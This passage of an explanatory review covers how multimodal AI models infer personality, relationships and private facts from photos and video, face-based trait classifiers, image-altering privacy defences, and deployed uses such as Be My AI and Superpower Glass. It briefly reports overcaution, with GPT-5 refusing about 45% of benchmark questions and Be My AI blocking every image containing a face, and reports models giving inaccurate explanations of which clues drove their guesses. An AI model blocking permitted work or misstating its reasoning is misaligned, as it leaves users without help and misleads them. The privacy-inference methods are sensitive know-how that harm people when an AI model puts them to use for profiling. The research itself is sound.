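- It answered up to seven multiple-choice questions about specific behaviour in the clip, such as when a change of expression occurred or which trait a gesture supported. Each question had six options.

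Kang and colleagues counted the ratings as right if at least three of the five traits matched the viewers' level, the explanation as sound if it scored at least seven, and the cues as found if the model answered at least half of the questions correctly. They then combined these into four rates, three for failures and one for success:

- **Prejudice rate:** among clips with the right ratings, the share in which the model did not find the cues.
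- **Confabulation rate:** among clips with the right ratings, the share in which the explanation was not sound.
- **Integration-failure rate:** among clips in which the model found the cues, the share with wrong ratings.
- **Holistic-grounding rate:** the share of all clips in which the model passed all three tasks.

The table shows some of the 27 models, with the share of individual ratings and cue questions that each got right.

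| Model | Ratings right | Cue questions right | Prejudice | Confabulation | Integration failure | All three passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.1% | 66.5% | 17.2% | 44.7% | 28.7% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% | 66.4% | 15.5% | 46.4% | 36.5% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.3% | 70.6% | 10.8% | 53.2% | 33.4% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2% | 49.7% | 40.7% | 48.4% | 46.1% | 16.8% |
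| Gemma 4 (31B) | 55.7% | 57.0% | 29.8% | 75.4% | 39.2% | 11.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.9% | 36.6% | 64.5% | 75.8% | 37.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 31.9% | 69.7% | 75.7% | 38.3% | 4.5% |

On average, the 27 models failed to find the cues in 51% of the clips they rated correctly. For the three best closed models, the average was about 15%. Overall, the models passed all three tasks on only 10% of all clips, and the best model did so on a third.

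In one clip, a young man talks about the video-editing software he uses. Viewers rated him low on extraversion, and so did GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash. Both models mentioned his calm or low-energy voice, and the grader gave their explanations similar marks, 7.8 and 8.2.

The cue question was then which trait his behaviour between 4.9 and 8.7 seconds most directly supported. In that span, his gaze drifts down and to the left while his face stays neutral and he keeps talking. Gemini 3 Flash chose the answer marked correct, low extraversion due to an inward-looking style of thinking. GPT-4o chose high conscientiousness, reasoning that he was thinking carefully. GPT-4o had the right rating and a plausible explanation, but it did not connect the rating to the moment that supposedly supports it.

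The example also exposes a weakness in the test. People often look away when they are trying to remember something, so GPT-4o's answer isn't absurd. The "correct" reading came from a language model that was given the viewers' rating and used behaviour to justify it. People checked that the behaviour occurred, and experts reviewed the questions, but the original online workers gave no reasons for their scores. They may have rated the man as introverted because of his voice, his clothes or the room behind him. The prejudice rate therefore measures whether a model can reconstruct a reasonable justification, which is not quite the same as whether it used the same cues as the viewers.

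Some of the ratings that count as right without the right cues will be safe guesses rather than prejudice in the ordinary sense. Viewers' scores were "medium" in 47.5% of cases, so always answering "medium" would beat eight of the 27 models on ratings, and only Gemini 3 Flash beats that strategy by more than ten points. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that the prejudice rate may partly reflect how they chose and worded the questions, and their leaderboard doesn't include human scores on the same questions.

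The results also depend on the pass marks. Raising the pass mark for explanations from seven to eight lowers the share of clips on which the best model passes all three tasks from 33.5% to about 4.7%. The order of the models changes little across different pass marks, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

Even so, a model that is good at naming the right level may be poor at finding evidence for it. Llama 4 Maverick ranked fourth on ratings but seventeenth on explanations and nineteenth on cues. Newer models are much better at locating behaviour in a clip but only slightly better at matching viewers' opinions of the person. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, the share of cue questions answered correctly rose from 31.9% to 66.4%, while the share of correct ratings rose only from 53.3% to 56.0%. One likely reason is that viewers' opinions are noisy, since a 15-second clip does not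 settle how open to experience somebody is.

Models rated neuroticism least accurately, with 37.7% of ratings correct on average, compared with 53% to 55% for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Among the cue questions, they were weakest on what was happening in a small region of the picture (30.7%) and on the timing of brief facial changes (34.6%). These low scores matter to anyone relying on a model's account of a fleeting expression, because the written explanation will sound equally confident whether or not the model located the expression.

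### Eyes, upright and upside down

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, which psychologists have used for decades, also uses an answer key based on consensus. It shows photographs cropped to the area around the eyes, each with a choice of four words for mental states. The test's developers chose the target words and kept those that enough judges agreed on. The photographs came from magazines, so no one knows what the people in them were feeling.

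Strachan and colleagues gave the test to GPT-4o in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*. The model did better than people on upright photographs and worse on inverted ones. People also find inverted faces harder, but GPT-4o made different errors, tending to choose the same wrong word each time it saw the same inverted photograph. It was also more accurate with White faces than with others, a difference the human participants did not show.

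A cautious user might ask a model the same question several times and trust an answer that stays the same. Santavirta and colleagues averaged five rounds of answers for a similar reason. Repetition reduces random errors but not systematic ones, and a model that gives the same wrong answer five times will look more reliable than one whose answers vary.

### What goes into a shared impression

Viewers' impressions depend partly on things that have little to do with the quality they are rating. In *Economic status cues from clothes affect perceived competence from faces*, Oh, Shafir and Todorov (2020) showed people the same faces with clothes that looked slightly richer or poorer. Viewers rated the faces as more competent when the clothes looked richer, even if they saw them for only about an eighth of a second or were told to ignore the clothing.

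The online workers who produced the First Impressions ratings behind MM-OCEAN rated women more favourably than men on most traits and White speakers more favourably than Black speakers, according to *Modeling, Recognizing, and Explaining Apparent Personality from Videos* (Escalante and colleagues, 2020). A model that matches these ratings closely has to reproduce some of that pattern. Kang and colleagues warn that the collection consists mostly of English speakers in Western settings, and they discourage using systems built on it to screen people without consent and fairness checks.

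In PIVOTS-Bench, annotators could select attire as the reason for a score, and one of the prompts tells models to look at it. That may be sensible for power, because a judge's robe does indicate a judge. Relying on such cues becomes a problem when a suit is taken as evidence of competence, or when viewers assume that two women chatting must be friends, as listeners in Bryant and colleagues' laughter study tended to do.

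A good defense of viewers' ratings is that people are often right when many of them agree. On FriendBench's video clips, the majority vote did better than the average person. Strangers' ratings also predicted the evaluations of the college teachers Ambady and Rosenthal studied, and the teachers' attractiveness explained little of this.

The strength of the reply depends on the source of the errors. Averaging cancels errors that differ from viewer to viewer, such as one person's odd reading of a smile, but keeps errors that most viewers share, such as the misreading of the five women on the speed dates.

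Researchers could measure how often viewers' consensus is right for each kind of relationship. They could ask viewers to rate closeness in the Seamless Interaction recordings, whose organisers know which pairs are friends, couples or strangers, and compare the ratings with those relationships. A benchmark with even a few dozen such clips could report how often a model is right when it agrees with viewers.

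## Private facts inferred from personal photos, videos and faces

Photos and videos can reveal private facts through objects, places and companions as well as behaviour. A uniform hanging on a door suggests a job, a street sign suggests a neighbourhood, and someone who appears in every holiday picture is probably a partner or relative. Multimodal models can combine such clues into a profile of a person's income, occupation, home, marital status or beliefs, even if that person never appears on camera. Researchers can usually score these profiles more reliably than impressions of warmth or closeness, because the people who supply the pictures know their own job and marital status.

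The background helps with relationships too. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) tested whether four models from Google and OpenAI could label the relationships between 1,109 pairs of people in 454 photographs as friends, family, couple, professional, commercial or no relationship. The models chose the right label for 67.5% to 73.1% of the pairs, while always answering "professional" would have scored 36%. The systems that Guan and colleagues tested on whole conversations did not beat the equivalent fixed answer. One reason may be that a photograph shows whether two people are in an operating theatre or beside a birthday cake, which a transcript may not mention. But the labels come from people who looked at the photographs, so the scores again measure agreement with viewers.

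### Seven facts from everyday videos

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 videos that 58 people in China had posted on platforms such as TikTok and Bilibili. Half of the videos lasted less than 26 seconds, and about four in five showed a person. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to infer seven facts about the person who made each video, and let them answer "unknown". Sixty people with an average age of 23 each judged ten videos with the same instructions.

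Zhang and colleagues call the models' ability superhuman. In one of the best results, GPT-4o mini, working from a single frame, was right 76.9% of the time when it named an occupation, compared with 29.9% for people. But it named one in only 3.5% of cases and answered "unknown" in the rest. People could also answer "unknown", but they did so only for location.

Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max answered much more often. The table gives its results on full videos. The last column counts "unknown" as a wrong answer.

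| Fact | Options | People right, all videos | Model right when it answered | Model said "unknown" | Model right, all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 67.1% | 79.0% | 25.5% | 58.8% |
| Age group | 6 | 55.7% | 49.9% | 19.0% | 40.4% |
| Education | 5 | 38.0% | 35.7% | 29.0% | 25.3% |
| Marital status | 4 | 47.6% | 66.6% | 63.3% | 24.4% |
| Monthly income | 6 | 22.8% | 18.4% | 26.2% | 13.5% |
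| Place of residence | Open | 20.9% | 37.3% | 25.7% | 27.7% |
| Occupation | 22 | 29.9% | 35.1% | 24.5% | 26.5% |

Across all videos, the model beat people only on place of residence. Random guesses in place of its "unknown" answers would have brought it to about 72% on gender, also better than people, but it would still have trailed them on the other five facts. The models were therefore superhuman only on the videos they answered. People also judged only about 100 of the 508 videos, since the 60 participants made 600 sets of guesses, six for each video.

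Human performance is a low baseline. People identified marital status correctly 47.6% of the time, less than the 51.6% they would have scored by always answering "single". They also barely agreed with each other, and their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

A model that rarely answers can still be useful to someone searching through many people. Given 100,000 videos, a model that named an occupation for 3.5% of them and was right in 76.9% of those cases would correctly label about 2,700 people. Someone curious about one neighbour would most likely learn nothing.

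Zhang and colleagues argue that video is riskier than still images because models learn from how events unfold. Their results only partly support this. Sets of 15 frames from a video beat single frames by 4.9 percentage points on average, but the full video beat them by only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. When they shuffled a video's order, accuracy on marital status fell from 72.0% to 61.1%, the largest drop for any fact. However, the model used in this test answered "unknown" about marital status for most videos, so the drop is based on few answers.

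### Which videos gave the most away

Accuracy was much higher when people were visible for more of the video. It averaged 12.2% for videos that showed people less than a fifth of the time and 39.2% for those that showed them most. It was also higher for close-ups than for long shots (43.9% against 36.7%). Fashion videos were particularly revealing, and models got the maker's age group right for 80% of them but for only about 22% of videos about pets or travel.

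Accuracy was lower for videos with more cluttered backgrounds, at 28.8% for those with three to five kinds of object and 41.8% for those with at most two. Videos with few objects may have shown more of the person, but extra objects can also mislead a model.

To find out which clues mattered, the researchers blurred one kind of object at a time and asked the model again. Blurring people lowered accuracy by 7.2 points for occupation, 5.9 for age and 5.0 for gender. It made no significant difference for education, marital status, income or location, so the model must have relied on the surroundings for those. Blurring televisions lowered accuracy for income by 5.0 points.

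The model's explanations of its guesses were often wrong. According to those explanations, mobile phones contributed heavily to its location guesses, but these guesses became 8.6 points more accurate when the phones were hidden. Someone who asks a model which object revealed private information about them may therefore remove the wrong one.

Some facts, such as income, remain hard to infer. Qwen-VL-Max scored 18.4% on income, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested models on invented social media profiles. The best model scored 78 on occupation, but every model scored below 6 on income. People often mention or show their work in their posts but rarely share their salary.

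All the videos came from Chinese users, and the researchers did not use the audio. The contributors knew what the study was about and may have held back their most revealing videos. The models tested are well over a year old, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Combining several pictures

Harmless pictures can reveal private facts when someone combines them. In an invented example, Anna posts a photograph of her breakfast on a balcony, with a blue-tiled table and a water tower in the distance. Ben posts his cat asleep on a blue-tiled table with the same tower behind it. Their employer's website has a team photograph that includes them both. No single picture suggests a relationship, but someone who sees all three can conclude that the two colleagues use the same balcony and may be living together, which neither has mentioned at work.

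The strength of this conclusion depends on how likely a match would be by chance. Suppose one balcony in 50 has such a table and one in 100 has that view. If the two are unrelated, an unconnected balcony would match both one time in 5,000. But if every flat facing the tower came with the same table, the table would add no evidence once the view matched, and the chance of a coincidence would be one in 100. A model that treats related clues as independent will be far too confident.

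Comparing more pictures also produces more coincidental matches. If each of a firm's 200 employees had posted one balcony picture, a program comparing every pair would make 19,900 comparisons and find about four coincidental matches on average, even if each pair had only a one in 5,000 chance of matching by coincidence. A genuine match could still have another explanation, since Ben might rent a room from Anna, or she might be looking after his cat.

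Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, describe the same effect within one image. A patient's wristband, a room number and a distinctive medical device may not identify anyone separately, but together they can narrow the possibilities to a few patients, and a hospital schedule could then identify which one. An older result about databases similarly shows that postcode, date of birth and gender are together enough to identify 87% of the US population.

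The researchers sorted private details into four levels, from those that identify a person outright, such as a recognisable face, to mostly harmless context, such as belongings. They then asked eight models to judge how sensitive images were. The leading models could tell serious cases from minor ones but tended to underestimate the risk from combinations of details. The researchers' own score has a related weakness, because it is designed so that one detail from a higher level always outweighs any number from lower levels. A picture full of small clues that together identify someone can therefore never score as high as a picture showing a full name.

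*The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models infer private facts from small sets of real photographs. The researchers recruited 251 people from 31 occupations, who each supplied ten photographs and reported 12 facts about themselves, including income, health, daily routine and personality type. In the researchers' system, HolmesEye, some models describe and compare the photographs, while others draw conclusions and request missing details. HolmesEye was 15.0% better than human judges at inferring abstract facts such as personality and leadership, and took about 3.5 minutes per person, compared with 11.5 minutes for a human.

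The volunteers had chosen pictures that subtly reflected the facts to be inferred, and some had substituted similar public images for their own. An ordinary album would contain more irrelevant pictures and probably fewer good clues. The personality labels are the volunteers' own types under Myers-Briggs, a popular scheme that many psychologists consider unreliable, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how well the system understands anyone's character.

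### Is linking the main risk?

*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 50 models on 36 kinds of private information in English and Chinese. It used 40 invented people, each with ten images and a written description, including faces, names, addresses and travel details. Some questions tested perception, such as spotting a face or copying out a card number. Others tested linking, such as deciding whether two images belong to the same person or working from a face to a place to an identity.

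The models scored much higher on linking than on perception. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.83 out of 1 on linking and 0.47 on perception. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning contributes more than perception to the risk to individuals.

The gap between the scores is weak support for this, because the questions differ in difficulty and grading. Copying out a long number exactly is a stricter task than deciding whether two documents match. Better evidence comes from changing only how a model works on the linking questions. Telling models to reason in explicit steps raised GPT-5's score from 0.52 to 0.57, Llama 4's from 0.85 to 0.91 and Qwen3-VL's from 0.86 to 0.93. So reasoning adds to the risk, but the models had most of the ability without that instruction.

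That ability is also widely available. A version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, scored 0.871 on linking, while a version eight times its size scored 0.874.

GPT-5 scored only 0.46 under the standard settings because it refused about 45% of the questions. It was right on 91% of those it answered. Its refusal rate rose from about 30% to 68% as the researchers raised its reasoning effort, and it was higher in Chinese (56%) than in English (43%). Qwen3-VL refused about 1% of the questions, so one model's refusals only weakly protect people, as with the audio models in FriendBench.

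The invented people make the test safe to publish but easier than real life. Each profile contains planted links, often through explicit identifiers such as a name or a face, so much of the task is matching records. This is closer to looking someone up than to inferring a fact from a photo of their living room. *PAL-Bench* (2026) is more like a real album. A system receives a series of dated photographs and has to report facts about the owner and the people around them, citing the photographs that support each claim. Comparing these citations with a hidden list of the relevant photographs can reveal correct answers based on the wrong evidence.

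Models can still make basic mistakes about what an image shows. Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, gave three small open models 8,000 photographs and asked whether each of 67 private details was present. The models agreed most on age group, gender, hair colour, spectators and partly hidden faces, all in plain view.

The models reported private details more often than the human annotators had. For each of those five details, the researchers checked 50 cases where all three models had reported something that the annotator had missed or left out. The models were right in 70% of these cases for spectators and 64% for age group, but in only 18% for gender, often because they had counted statues, drawings or dolls as people. The models only had to judge whether a photograph shows such a detail, for instance whether someone's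 age group is visible, so a high score is not evidence that a model can infer a hidden fact.

### Reading traits from a face

Some researchers claim that classifiers can predict sexual orientation, politics or personality from the face alone. The best-known example is *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018), which used photographs from a US dating site. Given one photograph each of a gay and a heterosexual person, its classifier identified the gay person 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five photographs per person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

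Wang and Kosinski presented their study as a warning about privacy. They also argued that the results fit a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape, a claim that drew much of the criticism.

People choose how they look in a dating photograph, and the choices differ between groups. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018), in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?*, surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. In pairs of one lesbian and one heterosexual woman, guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is heterosexual was right 63% of the time, with a random guess when both or neither did. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, such as whether she has long hair or works outdoors, raised this to 70%, close to the classifier's 71%.

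*A Replication Study* (2019) repeated the experiment on 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. The neural network scored 68% for men and 77% for women, so the basic result held, though this time the network did better on women than on men. A model given only heavily blurred faces scored 63% and 72%, so much of the signal does not depend on fine facial detail and may come from colours, brightness or hair.

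Wang and Kosinski's best reply is that the outline of the face alone gave 75% accuracy for men. Critics answered that the apparent outline depends on camera angle, since a photo taken from below makes the jaw look larger. But the replication found no relation between head position and sexual orientation in its photographs, which weakens this objection. How much of the remaining signal comes from anatomy is still unsettled.

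In *Facial Recognition Technology Can Expose Political Orientation from Naturalistic Facial Images* (2021), Kosinski applied a facial recognition program to profile pictures of more than a million people. Given a liberal and a conservative, the program identified the conservative 72% of the time, or 69% when the two were of the same age, gender and ethnicity. In 2024, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang photographed 591 people in a laboratory, with neutral expressions, hair tied back, and no make-up or jewellery. With age, gender and ethnicity held constant, the program's predictions correlated 0.22 with the volunteers' political views, and human raters' guesses correlated 0.21. By the conversion that Hall and colleagues used for thin slices, a correlation of 0.22 is equivalent to 61% accuracy.

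The two studies used different people and different measures, so the drop from 69% to 61% cannot be attributed entirely to the controls on appearance. A drop is what one would expect, though, if people express their politics partly through how they present themselves. Some predictive power remained after the controls, but a scrubbed face can still show weight, sun exposure and other effects of how a person lives.

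Results for personality are about as modest. *Assessing the Big Five Personality Traits Using Real-Life Static Facial Images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020) compared a program's predictions with the questionnaire scores of 12,447 volunteers. The average correlation was 0.24, equivalent to 62%. Unlike the First Impressions ratings, these scores come from the volunteers themselves, so the program's predictions reflect something besides strangers' prejudices.

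*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of program to the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 business school graduates. The extracted traits predicted school rank, pay, seniority and moves between jobs. They were only modestly related to grades and test scores, so they added information that an employer would not get from those.

This does not show that the program measured personality. A polished headshot may reflect money, ambition or a good photographer, and employers may pay more to people who look a certain way. If so, a firm that hired by such scores would favour the people the labour market already favours and attribute the choice to their character.

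Critics say that this research revives physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from facial features, which nineteenth-century writers used to support racial hierarchies and theories of born criminals. Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov (2017) argue in *Physiognomy's New Clothes* that a program trained on human choices can present those choices as facts of nature. This criticism is strong against claims that a face shows a person's inborn sexual orientation or character, but weaker against the claim that profile pictures reveal private information, which can be true even if every useful cue is a matter of grooming, such as a haircut. For someone living where homosexuality is a crime, a correct guess is about as dangerous whether it relies on inborn features or on grooming.

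Whether a classifier relies on grooming or facial bone structure affects how widely its results apply. Grooming varies between countries and decades, so a classifier that learned grooming cues from American dating profiles may fail elsewhere. People who know about those cues can also change how they look, but a signal from bone structure would be much harder to hide.

Even an accurate classifier wrongly flags many people when the trait is rare, which is why most of the "familiar" answers were wrong in the friends-and-strangers example. Wang and Kosinski simulated a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photographs of each. Of the 100 men the classifier ranked as most likely to be gay, 47 were. A government that acted on this list would accuse 53 heterosexual men and miss 23 gay men. The EU's AI Act prohibits using biometric data to sort individuals by sexual orientation or political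 opinion.

### Altering a picture before sharing it

One defence is to edit out the clues. VeilLens has a model list the details that support an unwanted inference, uses other software to outline and repaint them, then checks what a model can still infer. The user chooses how much to reveal, for example the country but not the city, and can reject any edit.

Jin and colleagues tested this on 500 street scenes from European cities. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40.2% of the originals within half a kilometre of the right spot, but only 14.6% of the edited versions. It still placed 36.4% of the edited scenes within 10 kilometres, so many of them still revealed the city. On a subset of 100 scenes, one round of editing cut the share that a model could place within one kilometre from 29% to 13%, and three rounds cut it to 5%.

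When the software anonymised both people's faces, the models' accuracy at identifying their relationship fell from around 70% to between 4.1% and 5.8%. This is lower than the 17% expected from guessing among the six options and the 36% from always answering "professional". The models had evidently stopped naming a relationship in most cases. The clothes, posture and setting were still visible, so someone who insisted on a best guess would probably get better than 5.8% accuracy.

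In a study of 25 people, participants preferred the edited picture in 106 of 150 choices, and 13 said they would be willing to use the tool as it was. By default, VeilLens sends the original photo to GPT-5, so the user has to trust one AI company with the photo to hide information from others. Jin and colleagues suggest running a model locally as the safer option.

Other defences adjust a picture's pixels so that it looks almost unchanged to people but a model misreads it or declines to answer. *Who Can See Through You?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three older models with 522 photographs. The models answered between 77% and 94% of private questions about the originals, and between 14% and 25% about the altered versions. They still answered about nine in ten ordinary questions about the altered photographs. Questions about occupation were among the hardest to block, probably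 because work clothes and workplaces are so distinctive.

The protection hardly carried over to other models, because each alteration exploits how one model processes images. This is a serious weakness, since a person posting a photograph cannot know which model someone will use on it.

Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMark*, tried to generalise the effect across age, gender, race, eye colour and weight. Their alterations cut mentions of these traits in descriptions by 60% to 86% on the models for which they were designed. The effect was much smaller on commercial models. Alterations designed on an open Qwen model cut such mentions by 26% for GPT-4o, compared with 13% for random noise of the same strength, and by only 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where random noise had no effect.

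Xing and colleagues report that the alterations gave some protection even after the routine re-encoding that websites apply to uploaded images. However, the alterations also made models worse at answering unrelated questions about the same pictures. The researchers caution against presenting the method to users as a guarantee, and they have not solved the problem of an attacker who knows about the alterations and tries to undo them.

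*Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) reports better transfer between models and between questions. Its method also allows the original image to be recovered without loss, which would remove one drawback of altering a family album to protect it. But a published picture stays online while models improve, so the alteration also has to work against future models.

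All these tools depend on the person who posts the picture to use them. A bystander in someone else's photograph cannot apply them, and nobody can apply them to copies that others have already saved. The tools also treat each picture separately, and Jin and colleagues list protection that takes earlier posts into account as future work. Such a tool would have no reason to flag Anna's breakfast photo, because the balcony reveals nothing until Ben posts the photo of his cat.

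## Systems in use for assistance, research, hiring and surveillance

Companies and public bodies already use software that judges people from pictures, voices and video. Reports about these systems often fail to distinguish between a company's claim that its software reads emotions, evidence from a trial that a system works, and the use of its output by managers or officials, who may act on it whether or not anyone has shown that it works. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, most people who asked for a lie-detection program's advice followed it, and they would probably have followed a worse program too.

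The uses also differ in who bears the cost of a wrong judgment.

| Use | Who is judged | Who benefits | Did the people judged agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing scenes to blind users | Anyone in the picture | The blind user | Seldom asked |
| Emotion cues for autistic children | Relatives and therapists | The child | Yes, in the trial |
| Monitoring in care and therapy | The patient | Patient and carers | Sometimes a parent or relative agrees for them |
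| Rating film scenes for research | Actors playing a part | Researchers | Not to this use |
| Scoring job interviews | The applicant | The employer | On paper, but refusing can cost the job |
| Monitoring staff | The worker, sometimes the customer | The employer | Often a condition of the job |
| Cameras in stations | Passengers | The operator | No |
| Camera glasses | Bystanders | The wearer | Rarely |

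### Descriptions for blind users

The Be My Eyes app connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. Its Be My AI feature replaces the volunteer with an OpenAI model, which describes a photograph and answers questions about it. For *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 users and examined 50 descriptions that users had shared with them or posted online. The users said the feature helped them in social situations, for instance by describing the people around them. It also got people's age or gender wrong and offered its own interpretation of how people and animals were getting on. Users then relied on their hearing or their own judgment, or asked a sighted person.

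Fourteen regular users can show what kinds of error occur but not how often. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind or low-vision people a similar app, built on GPT-4o, for two weeks in late 2024 and counted errors in the 551 uses they collected. The first description of a photograph contained no invented details in 91.8% of cases, but the model answered 22.2% of follow-up questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. Some errors were hard to notice, such as a medicine dose given as 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

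Users were nonetheless fairly satisfied, at 4.13 out of 5, compared with 2.76 in the team's earlier study of an older captioning program. These ratings cover every kind of picture, including food packets and aeroplane seats, so they don't measure how well the model described people. The researchers classed some questions as unanswerable, such as what emotion a cat in a photograph was feeling. Many questions about what a friend feels or intends are also unanswerable from a photograph, and a blind user can't check the model's answer by looking.

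The people in the photographs have usually not given consent, which led to a dispute when the feature was new. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (September 2023), Be My Eyes warned users that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave them out of descriptions for privacy reasons. The Deccan Herald reported that the model could recognise specific people, which gave OpenAI reason to worry. David Redmond, a blind user, wrote that the app once gave him someone's name without his asking, then began to block every image containing a face.

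Be My Eyes replied that its users wanted faces described, not identified. Without descriptions, they couldn't check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs as sighted people do. The block evidently did not last, because the users Xie and colleagues interviewed were getting descriptions of people's age and gender. Blind users also gain some privacy of their own. One respondent to a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) valued doing everyday tasks with more anonymity than a sighted helper allows.

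The conflict with bystanders is about more than faces. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, describes a study in which Akter and colleagues questioned 128 visually impaired people and 136 sighted bystanders. The visually impaired group most wanted to know about expressions, gestures and activities, because these help them deal with other people. Bystanders were least willing to share this information, most of all with someone wearing camera glasses. Both groups worried that a model would misread a bystander's expression or intentions.

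### Aids for autistic people

Superpower Glass is an emotion-reading aid for children with autism that has been tested in a careful trial. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Superpower Glass Improves Socialization in Children with Autism* explains how it works. The child wears Google Glass, which has a camera and a small display. When the software finds a face, a green box lights up at the edge of the child's view. The software then classifies the expression as one of eight types, such as happy, angry or neutral, and the child sees an emoji and hears a spoken cue. In one game, the child tells a parent a joke and tries to produce a smile. In another, the parent acts out an emotion for the child to guess.

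Voss and colleagues published the randomised trial in 2019, with 71 children aged 6 to 12 who were already receiving behavioural therapy. Forty of them also used the glasses at home for six weeks, and 31 had therapy alone. The estimated benefit was 4.58 points on the socialisation part of the Vineland scales, a standard measure of everyday skills. That is about as much as standard therapy achieves. There was no significant benefit on the other three main measures, two of which tested whether children recognised emotions, the skill the glasses are meant to teach.

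The trial therefore supports the claim that the programme helped, but it does not show that reading emotions was the reason. The Vineland scores rely on reports from caregivers, who knew which children had the glasses. The control group had no dummy glasses, so the benefit could have come from extra family play sessions. Families completed an average of only 12 of the 24 planned sessions. The lead researcher, Dennis Wall, expected more use to bring better results. He founded Cognoa, a company that licensed the technology.

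The people being judged were mostly relatives who had joined the trial. During free play, though, the glasses gave cues about anyone who interacted with the child, and the app saved video of the sessions, so it could record a visiting family friend.

Later research has not settled whether such aids work. Kuca, Stencel and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported therapeutic interventions for autism spectrum disorder*, found 14 eligible studies up to the end of 2025. Most had fewer than 20 participants, and none included adults. In one of the newer studies, Min Fan and colleagues had 12 young children play web games in which they recognised, copied and produced facial expressions. The children's recognition scores rose from 2.19 to 3.07, but there was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the games.

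Some aids train users to recognise expressions instead of interpreting other people's faces for them. *Assessing the effectiveness of multi-session online emotion recognition training in autistic adults* (Reed, Bastiani and colleagues, 2025) compared training on pictures of faces with a sham version in 184 adults who identified as autistic. Those who had the real training recognised expressions more accurately by the fourth session. This is better evidence on emotion recognition than the glasses trial produced, although improving on a computer task is easier than improving in everyday life.

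Unlike most such tools, *NeuroWise* (2026) coaches non-autistic people. It is based on the "double empathy problem", the idea that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people come from differences on both sides. Users practise a difficult conversation while the software explains what the autistic partner may be experiencing. A 30-person evaluation compared it with an ordinary chatbot. Because the conversation is practice, a wrong explanation harms no real partner directly, but users could carry the mistake into later conversations with autistic people.

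### Care and research

In care, the patient is often both the person judged and the person meant to benefit. Kuca and colleagues describe a classroom system for autistic children aged about four. An Apple Watch and other sensors track a child's heart rate, skin response and hand movements, and the software recommends changes to the surroundings. Reports of problem behaviour fell significantly between the session without the system and the sessions with it. However, there were only three half-hour sessions and the comparison group was children without autism, so the drop may reflect the children settling in. Kuca and colleagues list consent as a concern for continuous monitoring, particularly with children.

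There is less evidence on older people. *Smart Glasses for Older Adults With Cognitive Impairment* covers 13 articles, four of which describe glasses that give carers information about the wearer's location or behaviour. Many of the devices were bulky prototypes. *AI-Enabled Smart Glasses for Active Aging* found only six studies, with samples of 5 to 62 people. Someone with dementia may agree to such monitoring and later become unable to understand or withdraw that agreement, and a short pilot is unlikely to reveal this.

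The clearest saving of effort is in social science. People spent more than 10,000 hours rating the film scenes for the Turku study, while ChatGPT took a few hours, according to the University of Turku's *AI can evaluate social situations similar to humans* (2025). The researchers then used each set of ratings to map the brain networks that respond to social situations, and the two maps were very similar. Agreement with viewers is the right standard for this purpose.

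The same announcement suggests that such models could monitor patients' well-being or predict abnormal situations on security cameras. These new uses would have to be judged against a different standard. A nurse needs to know whether a patient is in pain, not whether a viewer would think so, and the study provides no evidence on whether the models can detect actual pain.

### Interviews for jobs and at borders

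Video interviews are an obvious market because applicants face a camera and all answer the same questions. HireVue, a US company that sells interview software, used to include facial movements in its scores. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about the company to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis, saying this no longer added much to what the software could predict from applicants' words, which the company continued to score.

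Sellers rarely come closer than this to admitting that a feature was not worth having. Employers had been receiving scores that included it, and rejected applicants could not have known whether a raised eyebrow had affected their score. The claim that AI can read honesty from applicants' faces persists, as the recent study of "selling and/or lying" shows.

Practice can also raise interview scores. In one small trial reviewed by Kuca and colleagues, seven young autistic people spent ten hours rehearsing with a virtual interviewer. They improved significantly more in mock interviews than seven others who had only their usual support. A system that scored interviews would therefore partly rank applicants by who had been coached.

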